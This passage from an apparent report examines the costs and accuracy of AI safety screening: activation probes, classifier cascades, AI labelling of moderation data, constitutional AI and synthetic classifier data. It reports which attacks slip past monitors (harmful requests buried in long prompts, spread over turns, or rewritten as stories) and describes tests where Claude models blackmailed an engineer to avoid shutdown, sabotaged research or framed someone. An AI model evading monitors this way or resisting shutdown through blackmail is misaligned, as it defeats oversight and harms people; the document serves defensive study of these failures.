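Google has also put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt. The paper reports error rates separately for each kind of traffic, which shows where the probes fail. The table compares a basic probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, with the improved probe that the team selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given written instructions.

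| Test | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI to avoid detection missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

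The basic probe fails on long prompts because it averages across tokens, so a few suspicious ones barely move the mean. These tests hid a harmful request in as much as a million tokens of ordinary code. The selected probe computes a score for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which solved most of the problem without any long prompts in the training data. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

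Better design helped much less against the attacks in the last row. Another Gemini model produced these by rewriting each harmful request as part of a story, and the selected probe missed more than four in ten. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, but Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its output. The results are compatible because the tests had different aims. Google counted every prompt that got through, and its probes checked only the prompt. Anthropic's probe keeps running while the model answers, and to succeed, its testers needed a single method that produced detailed answers to most of eight questions. Google also gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when it set its thresholds.

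Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's, which escalates everything above a threshold. Google accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, sending about 8 per cent of cases onward produced fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap. The paper also reports that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, an 8 per cent escalation rate would cut the cost only about twelvefold. The larger saving must therefore apply to a setting that escalates less, or where the escalated prompts are much shorter than average.

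### Cheaper methods and unfamiliar attacks

Developers can also save money without access to a model's activations. Majhi and colleagues calculated that the cheapest classifier in their cascade, which scores a prompt by the words it contains, costs $0.17 per million requests on an ordinary processor. They put the cost of a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters at $13.54. The two are almost equally accurate on familiar kinds of jailbreak.

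Both prices are tiny compared with the cost of human reviewers. The invented service spent 85 cents per thousand exchanges on reviewers, or $850 per million. If the larger classifier reduced false flags by even 2 per cent, it would save $17 in review per million exchanges, more than its entire cost. Choosing the cheapest classifier makes sense only if it produces no more false flags than the alternatives, or if the developer does not plan to review flagged exchanges.

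Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger problem. The low-compute classifiers confidently passed most attacks from new sources, catching only 6 to 27 per cent, because a word-based classifier gives almost no weight to words that were not in its training data. When attacks were disguised by swapping letters for numbers and inserting invisible characters, however, the best low-compute classifier still caught 94 per cent, while the 2-billion-parameter model caught 56 per cent.

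Mamba-130M, a small neural network, caught 97.5 per cent of unfamiliar attacks in one test, at $6.80 per million requests. But the test contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, and the published accuracy implies that Mamba wrongly flagged about 42 of those 100. A classifier with a false positive rate anything near that would be useless on real traffic.

Probes can be made more discriminating with little extra compute. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that works as a cascade. It computes the usual weighted sum first, and adds terms for how activations combine only if the result is ambiguous. On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, this matched the accuracy of always computing every term, with little more compute than the simplest probe. The simplest probe already uses almost no compute, so the cascade's saving hardly matters.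 Greater accuracy would be more valuable, because a first stage that makes fewer mistakes escalates fewer harmless exchanges.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes with separate classifiers on the same answers from the same model. The best separate classifier needed about 760,000 times as much extra compute as the most balanced probe. This ratio is larger than the one in Anthropic's example mainly because the probe read only one layer. While answers were still being generated, the separate classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and the probe caught 91.3 per cent. The probe wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of safe answers, compared with 5.8 per cent for the classifier. On complete answers, the separate classifier was somewhat more accurate overall.

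A more elaborate probe has since outperformed a text-based monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Reflection AI trained a probe that carries information from earlier tokens into each score. They used more than a million labelled passages from the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a monitor built on the general-purpose language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 per cent. Both were set to flag no more than 5 per cent of a difficult set of harmless cases. That limit may suit a first stage of screening, but it would be far too high for blocking users automatically.

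*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way Anthropic reuses the main model's work. In *self-assessment*, the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, and Claude rates the safety of the conversation. The conversation is still in the model's working memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The assessment comes after the answer, so it helps to find abusive accounts but cannot stop the first harmful reply. At a billion conversations a day, a 1 per cent false positive rate would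 mean about 10 million false flags a day, far too many for people to read without further sorting.

### Where the savings shrink

Anthropic's 1 per cent figure covers one field of harm, and a public chatbot needs protection in many. Most of the compute for covering more fields would go to extra escalations, because the probes themselves use almost none. If a developer added nine more fields, and each of the ten probes escalated a different 5.5 per cent of traffic, 55 per cent of exchanges would reach the second stage. Average compute would be 0.55 units, more than the older two-stage cascade needed for weapons alone. Refusals could rise in the same way, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. In practice the probes would often flag the same exchanges, and one larger classifier could apply several policies at once, so the true figures should be lower. Other fields may be harder to screen, though. Many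 more people ask a chatbot for help with code than discuss nerve agents with it, and Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble ordinary security work.

Once the first stage uses very little compute, the total depends almost entirely on the escalation rate, which can change without warning. Guan and colleagues set the threshold of their most balanced probe to flag 1 per cent of safe answers, but it flagged 6.8 per cent of those in the test. A similar error in a live cascade would make the second stage use nearly seven times as much compute as planned.

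A company also has to rebuild its probe for each new model. Retraining takes little compute, but repeating the tests is likely to take much more work, and Anthropic's 1,736 hours of attacks apply to a probe on Sonnet 4.5. A separate classifier reads only text, so it can move from one model to the next with less work. A probe therefore saves compute on every exchange but adds work for every release, which suits a company with billions of exchanges and a few models, but not one with many models and few users.

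A probe no longer saves compute when it is applied to another model's answers, or to old conversations whose activations nobody kept, because the developer has to run the text through the probe's own model first. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues used a probe on a 32-billion-parameter model to score the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Checking each token took more than twice as many operations as writing it. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would have needed about an eighth as much compute as running the text through the 32-billion-parameter model. Companies that build on a closed model through an API also can't reuse its activations, since they usually receive only its text, and have to pay for a classifier that works on text.

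Even where activations are available, counting operations leaves out some of the cost. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) treats its near-zero figure for a probe as a lower bound because the figure excludes extracting the activations, storing them and moving them between chips. Alfano and colleagues measured a full installation, in which their probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users. To achieve that, they ran the probe on an additional graphics processor. If the model occupied eight such processors, the ninth would add 12.5 per cent to the hardware, unless several copies of the model could share it.

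## Using AI to label training and test data

A probe uses almost no compute, but its developer needs labelled examples to train it, more to test it, and new ones whenever a policy changes. People used to supply nearly all of these labels. AI models can now produce most of them for a small fraction of the price, while experts write the instructions, settle hard cases and check the AI's work.

### What a human label costs

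The cost of one label is roughly:

hourly pay × hours per judgement × number of judgements

Hourly pay varies widely. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that outsourced moderators for Meta in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month, or less than 40 pence an hour for full-time work. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, people who grade AI responses for the platform Outlier said they earned $4 to $5 an hour once they counted unpaid training and meetings.

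Specialist work pays far more. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offered $40 an hour for safety annotation in its job advertisement *AI Data Trainer, Safety* (2025). For jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for safety work and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). For law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised a median of $300. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

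A judgement that takes three minutes costs $2 at $40 an hour, $4.50 at $90 and $15 at $300. Because people disagree about hard cases, a developer may want three judgements on each. With experts paid $300 an hour, that would cost $45 per example, plus the cost of resolving any disagreements.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI on the same 1,500 short videos. Professional reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that others have since overtaken, cost $28, or less than 2 cents a video. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, the people scored 0.98 and the model 0.91. The underlying scores imply a wider gap on harmless videos, with the model wrongly flagging about 17 per cent of them and the people about 2 per cent. The comparison favours the people,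 because their own labels, with some corrections by a senior colleague, served as the right answers.

Labelling can also harm the people who do it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Türkiye TikTok content moderators sue employer over poor conditions and union retaliation* describes interviews with 13 current and former moderators, who removed videos of child abuse, extreme violence and self-harm for £400 to £738 a month. Almost all said the work had affected them, and several reported depression, stress or trouble sleeping. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that they worked eight- to nine-hour shifts and had to agree with a separate checking team at least 94 per cent of the time. AI labelling can spare people most of this material, but someone still has to look at the examples used to test the AI.

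### AI labels in bulk, with people checking

Pinterest measures what share of views goes to content that breaks each of its policies. When people did the labelling, it could measure this only monthly or quarterly. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe measures it every day.

The system begins by drawing a sample that favours popular and risky items. Each item gets a weight:

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

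Here *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small number ε gives every item some chance of selection, even if its risk score is very low. The exponents ν and γ set how much views and risk affect the weight. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the weight is close to views multiplied by risk. If two items have the same number of views and risk scores of 0.5 and 0.01, the first is about fifty times as likely to enter the sample.

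Such a sample contains far too much harm, so the system corrects for it by dividing each item's views by its chance of selection, *p*:

estimated prevalence = sum of (violating views / *p*) ÷ sum of (all views / *p*)

The riskier of the two items then counts one fiftieth as much as the other. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The risk scores affect only which items the system selects, so bad scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the margin of error grew by 63 per cent, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the true value.

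A language model then labels each item and gives a short reason, using a prompt with about 3,000 tokens of policy instructions. Before Pinterest relies on a new model or prompt, its labels must meet a standard on an expert gold set and come close to the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people label a random part of each day's sample, and staff repeat the gold-set test as they add new examples. When prevalence seems to jump, experts examine the flagged items that most affect the estimate before Pinterest accepts the rise as real.

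Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling cut operational cost more than tenfold and labelling time about fifteenfold. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of more than thirtyfold, but it compares one AI label with three human labels, so the saving per label is also more than tenfold. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy. At 65 cents per label, the cost of Levi and colleagues' reviewers, 50,000 human labels a day would cost almost $12 million a year, and a tenfold saving would reduce that to about $1.2 million.

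Dobi and colleagues say the AI labels are about as good as human ones, with F1 within 0.5 per cent and accuracy within 3.2 per cent. Those differences match Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the same test, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged harmless items 20 percentage points more often than a single trained reviewer, but it also caught more violations, which offset the false flags in its F1 score.

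Newer models do much better. The table shows Dobi and colleagues' later results for one policy, in percentage points relative to a single trained, non-expert reviewer.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Three AI reviews, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 |

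Some of the improvement may come from better prompts and a corrected gold set. The models also differ widely in recall, so a developer that switches models without repeating the gold-set test could start missing many more violations.

### Sending experts only the confusing cases

Most examples do little to improve a classifier because it already labels them correctly. Active learning saves expert time by selecting the examples the model is unsure how to classify and asking people to label those. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google does this for unsafe advertisements.

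A language model first labels a large set of ads using a short description, such as a definition of clickbait. Software then groups the ads labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately by similarity. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a benign one, the software finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. The team uses some of the experts' labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process until the model stops improving.

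Experts often disagree about such ads, so Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when nearly everything is harmless, because two people who each marked 95 per cent of ads benign at random would still agree on 90.5 per cent of them. If two reviewers who each mark 95 per cent of ads benign agree on 95 per cent of them, kappa is only 0.47, or (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905).

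Google trained two small models on two tasks, once with about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers and once with a few hundred from experts. The table gives each model's agreement with experts.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
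| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65 per cent with far less data, and the smaller one did as well as before. But neither came close to the experts' agreement with one another.

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to production systems with larger models. Krause and Chang say these systems have used up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality, but they give no results for them. In the experiment, the training sets shrank by a factor of 220 to 400, from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450. The experts also labelled 150 to 250 examples for testing.

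The cost falls less than the number of labels, because experts cost more than crowd workers and two experts judged each example. Suppose the easier task needed 650 examples in all, at $4.50 per expert judgement. The experts would cost $5,850, while 100,000 crowd labels at 65 cents each would cost $65,000. Using about 150 times fewer labels would therefore cut the cost only about elevenfold.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from active learning. The expert sets had better labels and a much higher share of harmful examples, about 40 per cent compared with 5 per cent. Training a model on a few hundred randomly chosen examples with expert labels would have helped separate these effects, but Krause and Chang report no such test. They say that expert agreement generally has to exceed 0.8 for the method to beat crowd labels reliably. Active learning can also overlook a kind of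 harm that the first model consistently labels benign, because there are no nearby examples with the opposite label to flag it.

### One judgement for many copies

Advertisers repeatedly upload the same images with small changes. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google used this repetition at a time when running a large model on every ad was too expensive.

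The system started with 400 million images collected over 30 days and selected those that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations or had high scores from cheaper classifiers. It removed duplicates and chose a varied sample of the rest, which left fewer than 400,000 images for the large model. It then copied the model's labels to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. Policy experts had to write and test the model's prompt only once per policy. The system labelled about twice as many images as Google's older classifier and cut views of image ads that violated one policy on sexual content by more than 15 per cent.

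Copying a verdict also copies any mistake in it, so one wrong judgement on an image with a thousand copies becomes a thousand wrong labels. Some content also changes meaning with its context. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress", which is harmless until it appears beside a search for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Chat has the same problem, since a question about fumigant gas in an empty greenhouse and one about the same gas in an occupied room may differ by only a word or two.

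Google's newer system therefore judges each ad together with the search. It still uses similarity to find promising examples, but a model labels each pair separately. People labelled several thousand examples to train a large "teacher" model, which then labelled billions more. Those labels trained a small "student" model that can check about 100 billion search-and-ad pairs a day. In a live test, the student reduced offensive pairs by more than 80 per cent compared with the previous classifier, at the same false positive rate. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, by the end of 2025 the company was also reviewing most new ads in one common search format as soon as advertisers created them.

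### Rare harms and false labels

When harm is rare, false positives distort AI labels just as they distort classifier flags. In the earlier example, 0.1 per cent of items were harmful, and the classifier caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of the 1,899 items flagged per million, 999 were harmless. An AI labeller with the same error rates would label 0.19 per cent of items as harmful, almost twice the true share.

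A developer that knows the labeller's error rates can remove this bias with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from medical screening:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In this case:

(0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.001

This matches the true figure of 0.1 per cent. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, *f*. The formula would give 0.16 per cent if the developer believed *f* was 0.05 per cent, and 0.04 per cent if it believed *f* was 0.15 per cent. A mistake about recall changes the result less, since using 80 per cent instead of 90 would give 0.11 per cent.

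The developer can't take the false positive rate, *f*, from its gold set, because gold sets contain many borderline cases, which produce more errors than ordinary traffic. If *f* were set at 3 per cent, the formula would give a harmful share of about minus 3 per cent, which is impossible. Pinterest therefore estimates error rates from a random part of its daily sample. It applies the correction only when false positives make up a noticeable part of the measured total, or when the gap between AI and human labels grows large enough to look like a real trend.

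Measuring a small false positive rate directly takes a lot of human work. To estimate a rate of 0.1 per cent to within half its value, people would have to check about 15,000 harmless items. To get within a tenth, they would have to check about 380,000. Checking only flagged items takes much less work. The true share of harmful items equals the share flagged multiplied by the fraction of flags that are correct, divided by recall. Checking about 400 randomly chosen flags would give the fraction of correct flags to within five percentage points, which is accurate enough to estimate the true share to within about a tenth of its value if recall is known. But the fraction changes whenever the share of harmful items does, so staff have to keep repeating the check. Both methods also require measuring recall, which means finding harmful items that the labeller missed.

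The correction gives a more accurate total but doesn't show which labels are wrong. The total is enough for Pinterest, which uses these labels for measurement and not to act against users. A developer training a classifier has to fix the individual labels, because otherwise more than half of its "harmful" examples would be harmless. Having an expert check all 1,899 flagged items at $4.50 each would cost about $8,500, compared with $4.5 million for all one million items. The 100 missed items would still be labeled "allowed" and would train the classifier to miss similar ones.

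### Mistakes that the labeller and classifier share

When an AI labels both the training data and the test data, the test can fail to reveal the AI's labelling errors. Suppose the labeller catches 90 per cent of harmful messages and misses the rest, which are all in a certain slang. A classifier trained on its labels learns to treat messages in that slang as harmless. If the same labeller also labels the test set, the classifier can score 100 per cent recall while missing a tenth of the harmful messages.

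Kumar and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a separate, larger model with a different design to judge the live test. They also tested the student on examples that people had labelled, and it again did much better than the old classifier. But the 80 per cent reduction depends on the judge's labels, and the judge and the teacher both came from Google's Gemini family, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.

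Using several models to label data helps only if they make different mistakes. If three labellers each err 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time when their errors are unrelated, but 10 per cent of the time when they all make the same errors. In Pinterest's test, the AI majority matched the lowest false positive rate of any single model, but its recall was five points below that of one trained reviewer. Shared errors are also a risk when developers use AI feedback guided by written principles, or let classifiers label new data themselves to keep up with drift.

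Human experts aren't always more accurate than an AI judge. When Kumar and colleagues' judge disagreed with individual experts on borderline ads, a panel of policy experts sided with the judge more often than with them. A gold set with only one expert's label per example can therefore count a labeller's correct answers as errors.

### Gold sets grow with policies and languages

AI labellers tend to be weaker outside English. Every model that Levi and colleagues tested classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Kumar and colleagues say that Google's teacher model works best in English and other major languages. An overall score can hide such gaps. If a language makes up 1 per cent of a gold set of 1,000 examples, only ten examples are in that language, and the labeller could miss all the harmful ones with little effect on the overall score.

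Measuring a recall of 90 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 140 harmful examples. Adding an equal number of harmless ones brings the total to 280 for each policy. Ten policies would need 2,800 examples in one language and 56,000 in twenty. If two experts judged each example at $4.50 per judgement, the larger set would cost about $504,000. None of these figures depends on the number of users, and neither does the size of the samples that measure how common a harm is.

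User growth indirectly increases the need for labeled data when it brings new languages or when a developer aims to keep the total number of failures constant. As use grows, the developer needs more harmful examples to show that it has met that target.

Gold sets also need updates, which Kumar and colleagues call continuous and expensive. When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the existing gold set under the new rules. Staff compare the old and new labels to see which items the change affects, then retest every labeller, human and AI. Changing an AI labeller's prompt takes seconds, whereas retraining reviewers around the world is slow, so when AI does the labelling, the experts' work can become the slowest part of a policy change. To limit that work, Pinterest prioritises new examples that look least like those already in the set.

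Gold sets still cost little compared with reviewing flagged exchanges. The hypothetical service with a billion exchanges a day spends about $850,000 a day on reviewers, more than the twenty-language gold set would cost. More capable models make expert labelling more expensive, because a developer needs policies for the new things a model can help with and specialists to judge them. But at $300 an hour, two experts could label 280 examples for $8,400. Even if each judgement took an hour, the total would be $168,000 for one policy in one language.

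## Training from written principles instead of labelled cases

AI makes each label cheaper, but labels still go out of date when a policy changes. A developer can avoid many labels by working directly from written principles, using them to train the model itself, to generate training examples for a safety classifier, or to instruct a checking model each time it judges an exchange. All three methods replace some human labelling with compute. Training on the principles costs about the same however many people use the model, but the cost of including them in every check grows with the number of exchanges.

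### Constitutional AI

In 2022, the usual way to make a chatbot harmless was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People typically compared tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and a *preference model* learned to predict their choices. Training then rewarded the chatbot for answers that the preference model scored highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human comparisons about harm with a constitution of 16 short principles.

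They began with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would usually comply with harmful requests. The method then had five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model critiques its own answer under one of the principles, and notes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy.
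3. The model rewrites the answer, and now advises against the idea. It goes through four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time.
4. Engineers train a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one under a random principle. These choices train the preference model, which then guides reinforcement learning as before.

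The AI used the constitution to make all 182,831 comparisons about harm, replacing one kind of human label. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the results.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it rarely evaded a question. But the test favoured this model, because Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers since collecting the labels used to train the other one. When it collected those labels, it asked workers only which answer was less harmful, and they often preferred a flat "I can't answer that". By the time of the test, it was telling workers to prefer refusals that gave reasons.

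The main saving comes when the standard changes. To update its outdated training data, Anthropic would have had to collect the human comparisons again, whereas it could edit the principles and generate the AI comparisons again. When some over-trained models scolded users or added stock reassurances, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but no less harmful. The largest models did almost as well without the critique step, so a developer could skip it to save compute.

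### What AI feedback saved

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the price of AI and human feedback for choosing the better of two summaries. Their AI labeller read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. At the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4, one label cost:

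2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.06

For the human price, they used Google's annotation service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words. A typical post and its two summaries came to 304 words:

304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67

At those prices, Bai and colleagues' 182,831 comparisons about harm would have cost about $122,000 with human labellers and $11,000 with an AI labeller. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller. A one-time saving of $111,000 is small for a large developer. The saving matters more to a developer that revises its rules often, or to a small team that could not have afforded the human labels.

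Lee and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of feedback. Human evaluators rated 88 per cent of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76 per cent after human feedback, and 64 per cent with neither. They judged only whether an answer was harmful, so a useless refusal would have counted as harmless. They had no clear preference between the two feedback-trained models on summaries or helpful conversation.

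Giving the AI labeller more detailed instructions and asking it to reason first raised its agreement with people from 76.1 to 78.0 per cent. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the better labels 59 per cent of the time. A few hours spent improving the instructions may therefore help more than thousands of extra labels, although Lee and colleagues tried this on only one task.

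AI feedback has since become a default method, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Its rule of thumb is that human labels contain more random error but less bias than AI labels. A developer can average out random errors by collecting more labels, but if an AI labeller consistently misreads a principle, more labels will repeat the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title, treats the effect of this bias on the finished model as a key question. One approach it describes is to combine many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones, which would keep some of the expert labelling that AI feedback was supposed to replace.

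### Examples that teach reasons

Written principles can save a developer far more if the model also applies them in situations its training never covered, because the developer then doesn't need new examples for each one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on this at Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude models acting as agents in fictional companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools that agents use.

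The team first had Claude generate thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, kept the responses in which the AI behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
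| Test-like dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone worked poorly, even though every example closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. Examples in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice in a chat were much less like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much test-like text.

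Claude used Anthropic's constitution to write the advice examples. It took one section at a time, invented a situation in which a user might be tempted to break a rule, and drafted an answer. It then reread the section and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this rewrite, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking each answer against the text, which human labellers would have done in earlier methods.

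Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of situations unlike the training examples, and found that training on advice improved the results but training on test-like dilemmas did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. Yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Training on test-like dilemmas can therefore be worse than not training on them, because the test stops revealing the misbehaviour while most of it remains.

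In a further experiment, the team trained models on documents instead of conversations, using AI-written texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. With a large enough set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

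The text costs very little to produce. Suppose generating a million tokens costs $15, and Claude writes five tokens of drafts and reviews for each one it keeps. The 3 million tokens of advice would cost $225, and the 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas would cost about $6,400. The researchers' time and the many training runs they need to find out which texts work cost more.

### How far the lessons carry

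Results from other work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a model on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs choosing to behave well, over a hundred times as much text as Anthropic's advice examples. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs behaving badly and gave a third no such documents. All three then received the same reasoning training.

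The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same on all but two tests. The copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, in line with Anthropic's results, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores on agent tasks did not differ significantly.

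OpenAI's study used documents about fictional AIs in a narrow set of situations, while Anthropic's used documents that explained a detailed set of values and attributed them to Claude by name. OpenAI also left out later safety training, which might have strengthened the effect. The comparison shows that a developer cannot expect good results just from adding more documents, but it does not show that documents are useless.

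In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which training on one dataset generalised and training on another, equally plausible one did not. Kutasov and colleagues also tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and say their methods might work less well as models become more capable.

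A developer who trains a model from written principles can spend less on labelled examples, but must put part of the saving into tests that differ from the training. The developer also can't assume that written principles will remove the need for outside screening.

### Turning rules into classifier data

Safety classifiers need training examples, and harmful ones are so rare in real traffic that finding enough takes a long search. For a new kind of weapon or attack, there may be none. Anthropic avoided this search for its first Constitutional Classifiers by using a constitution to generate the examples.

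In this case the constitution is a list of allowed and forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues give samples from one on chemical weapons. The forbidden topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the allowed topics, the classifier could learn to flag any mention of chemistry.

A model without safety training writes questions on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers. Each prompt specifies which kind of text to write, so nobody has to label the result afterwards. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the training data as "harmful" answers. The system then translates and rewords the examples and disguises them with known jailbreaks. It also uses a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

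A model can turn a small set of written rules into a very large training set. Suppose a constitution lists 50 forbidden and 50 allowed topics, and a model writes 100 examples for each topic, or 10,000 in total. Producing each example in ten languages and five styles gives 500,000 examples. At 1,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, generating them would cost $7,500. Paying experts $4.50 per label for the original 10,000 alone would cost $45,000, not including the work of finding those examples.

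To add a rule, the developer writes a new topic, generates examples, and retrains and retests the classifier. In the earlier fumigant case, staff could add "working out doses for an empty greenhouse" to the allowed topics and "gassing an occupied room" to the forbidden ones. The system could then generate hundreds of examples of each, but staff would still have to decide how to treat users who don't say whether the space is occupied before writing a rule for them.

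Synthetic examples are also limited by what the model that writes them tends to generate. Real users make spelling mistakes, paste in half a document, and ask harmless questions that no rule-writer would think of. Anthropic therefore added harmless questions from a contractor to the training data to reduce false flags. The remaining human examples were harmless, so they were easy to collect and did not expose workers to disturbing material.

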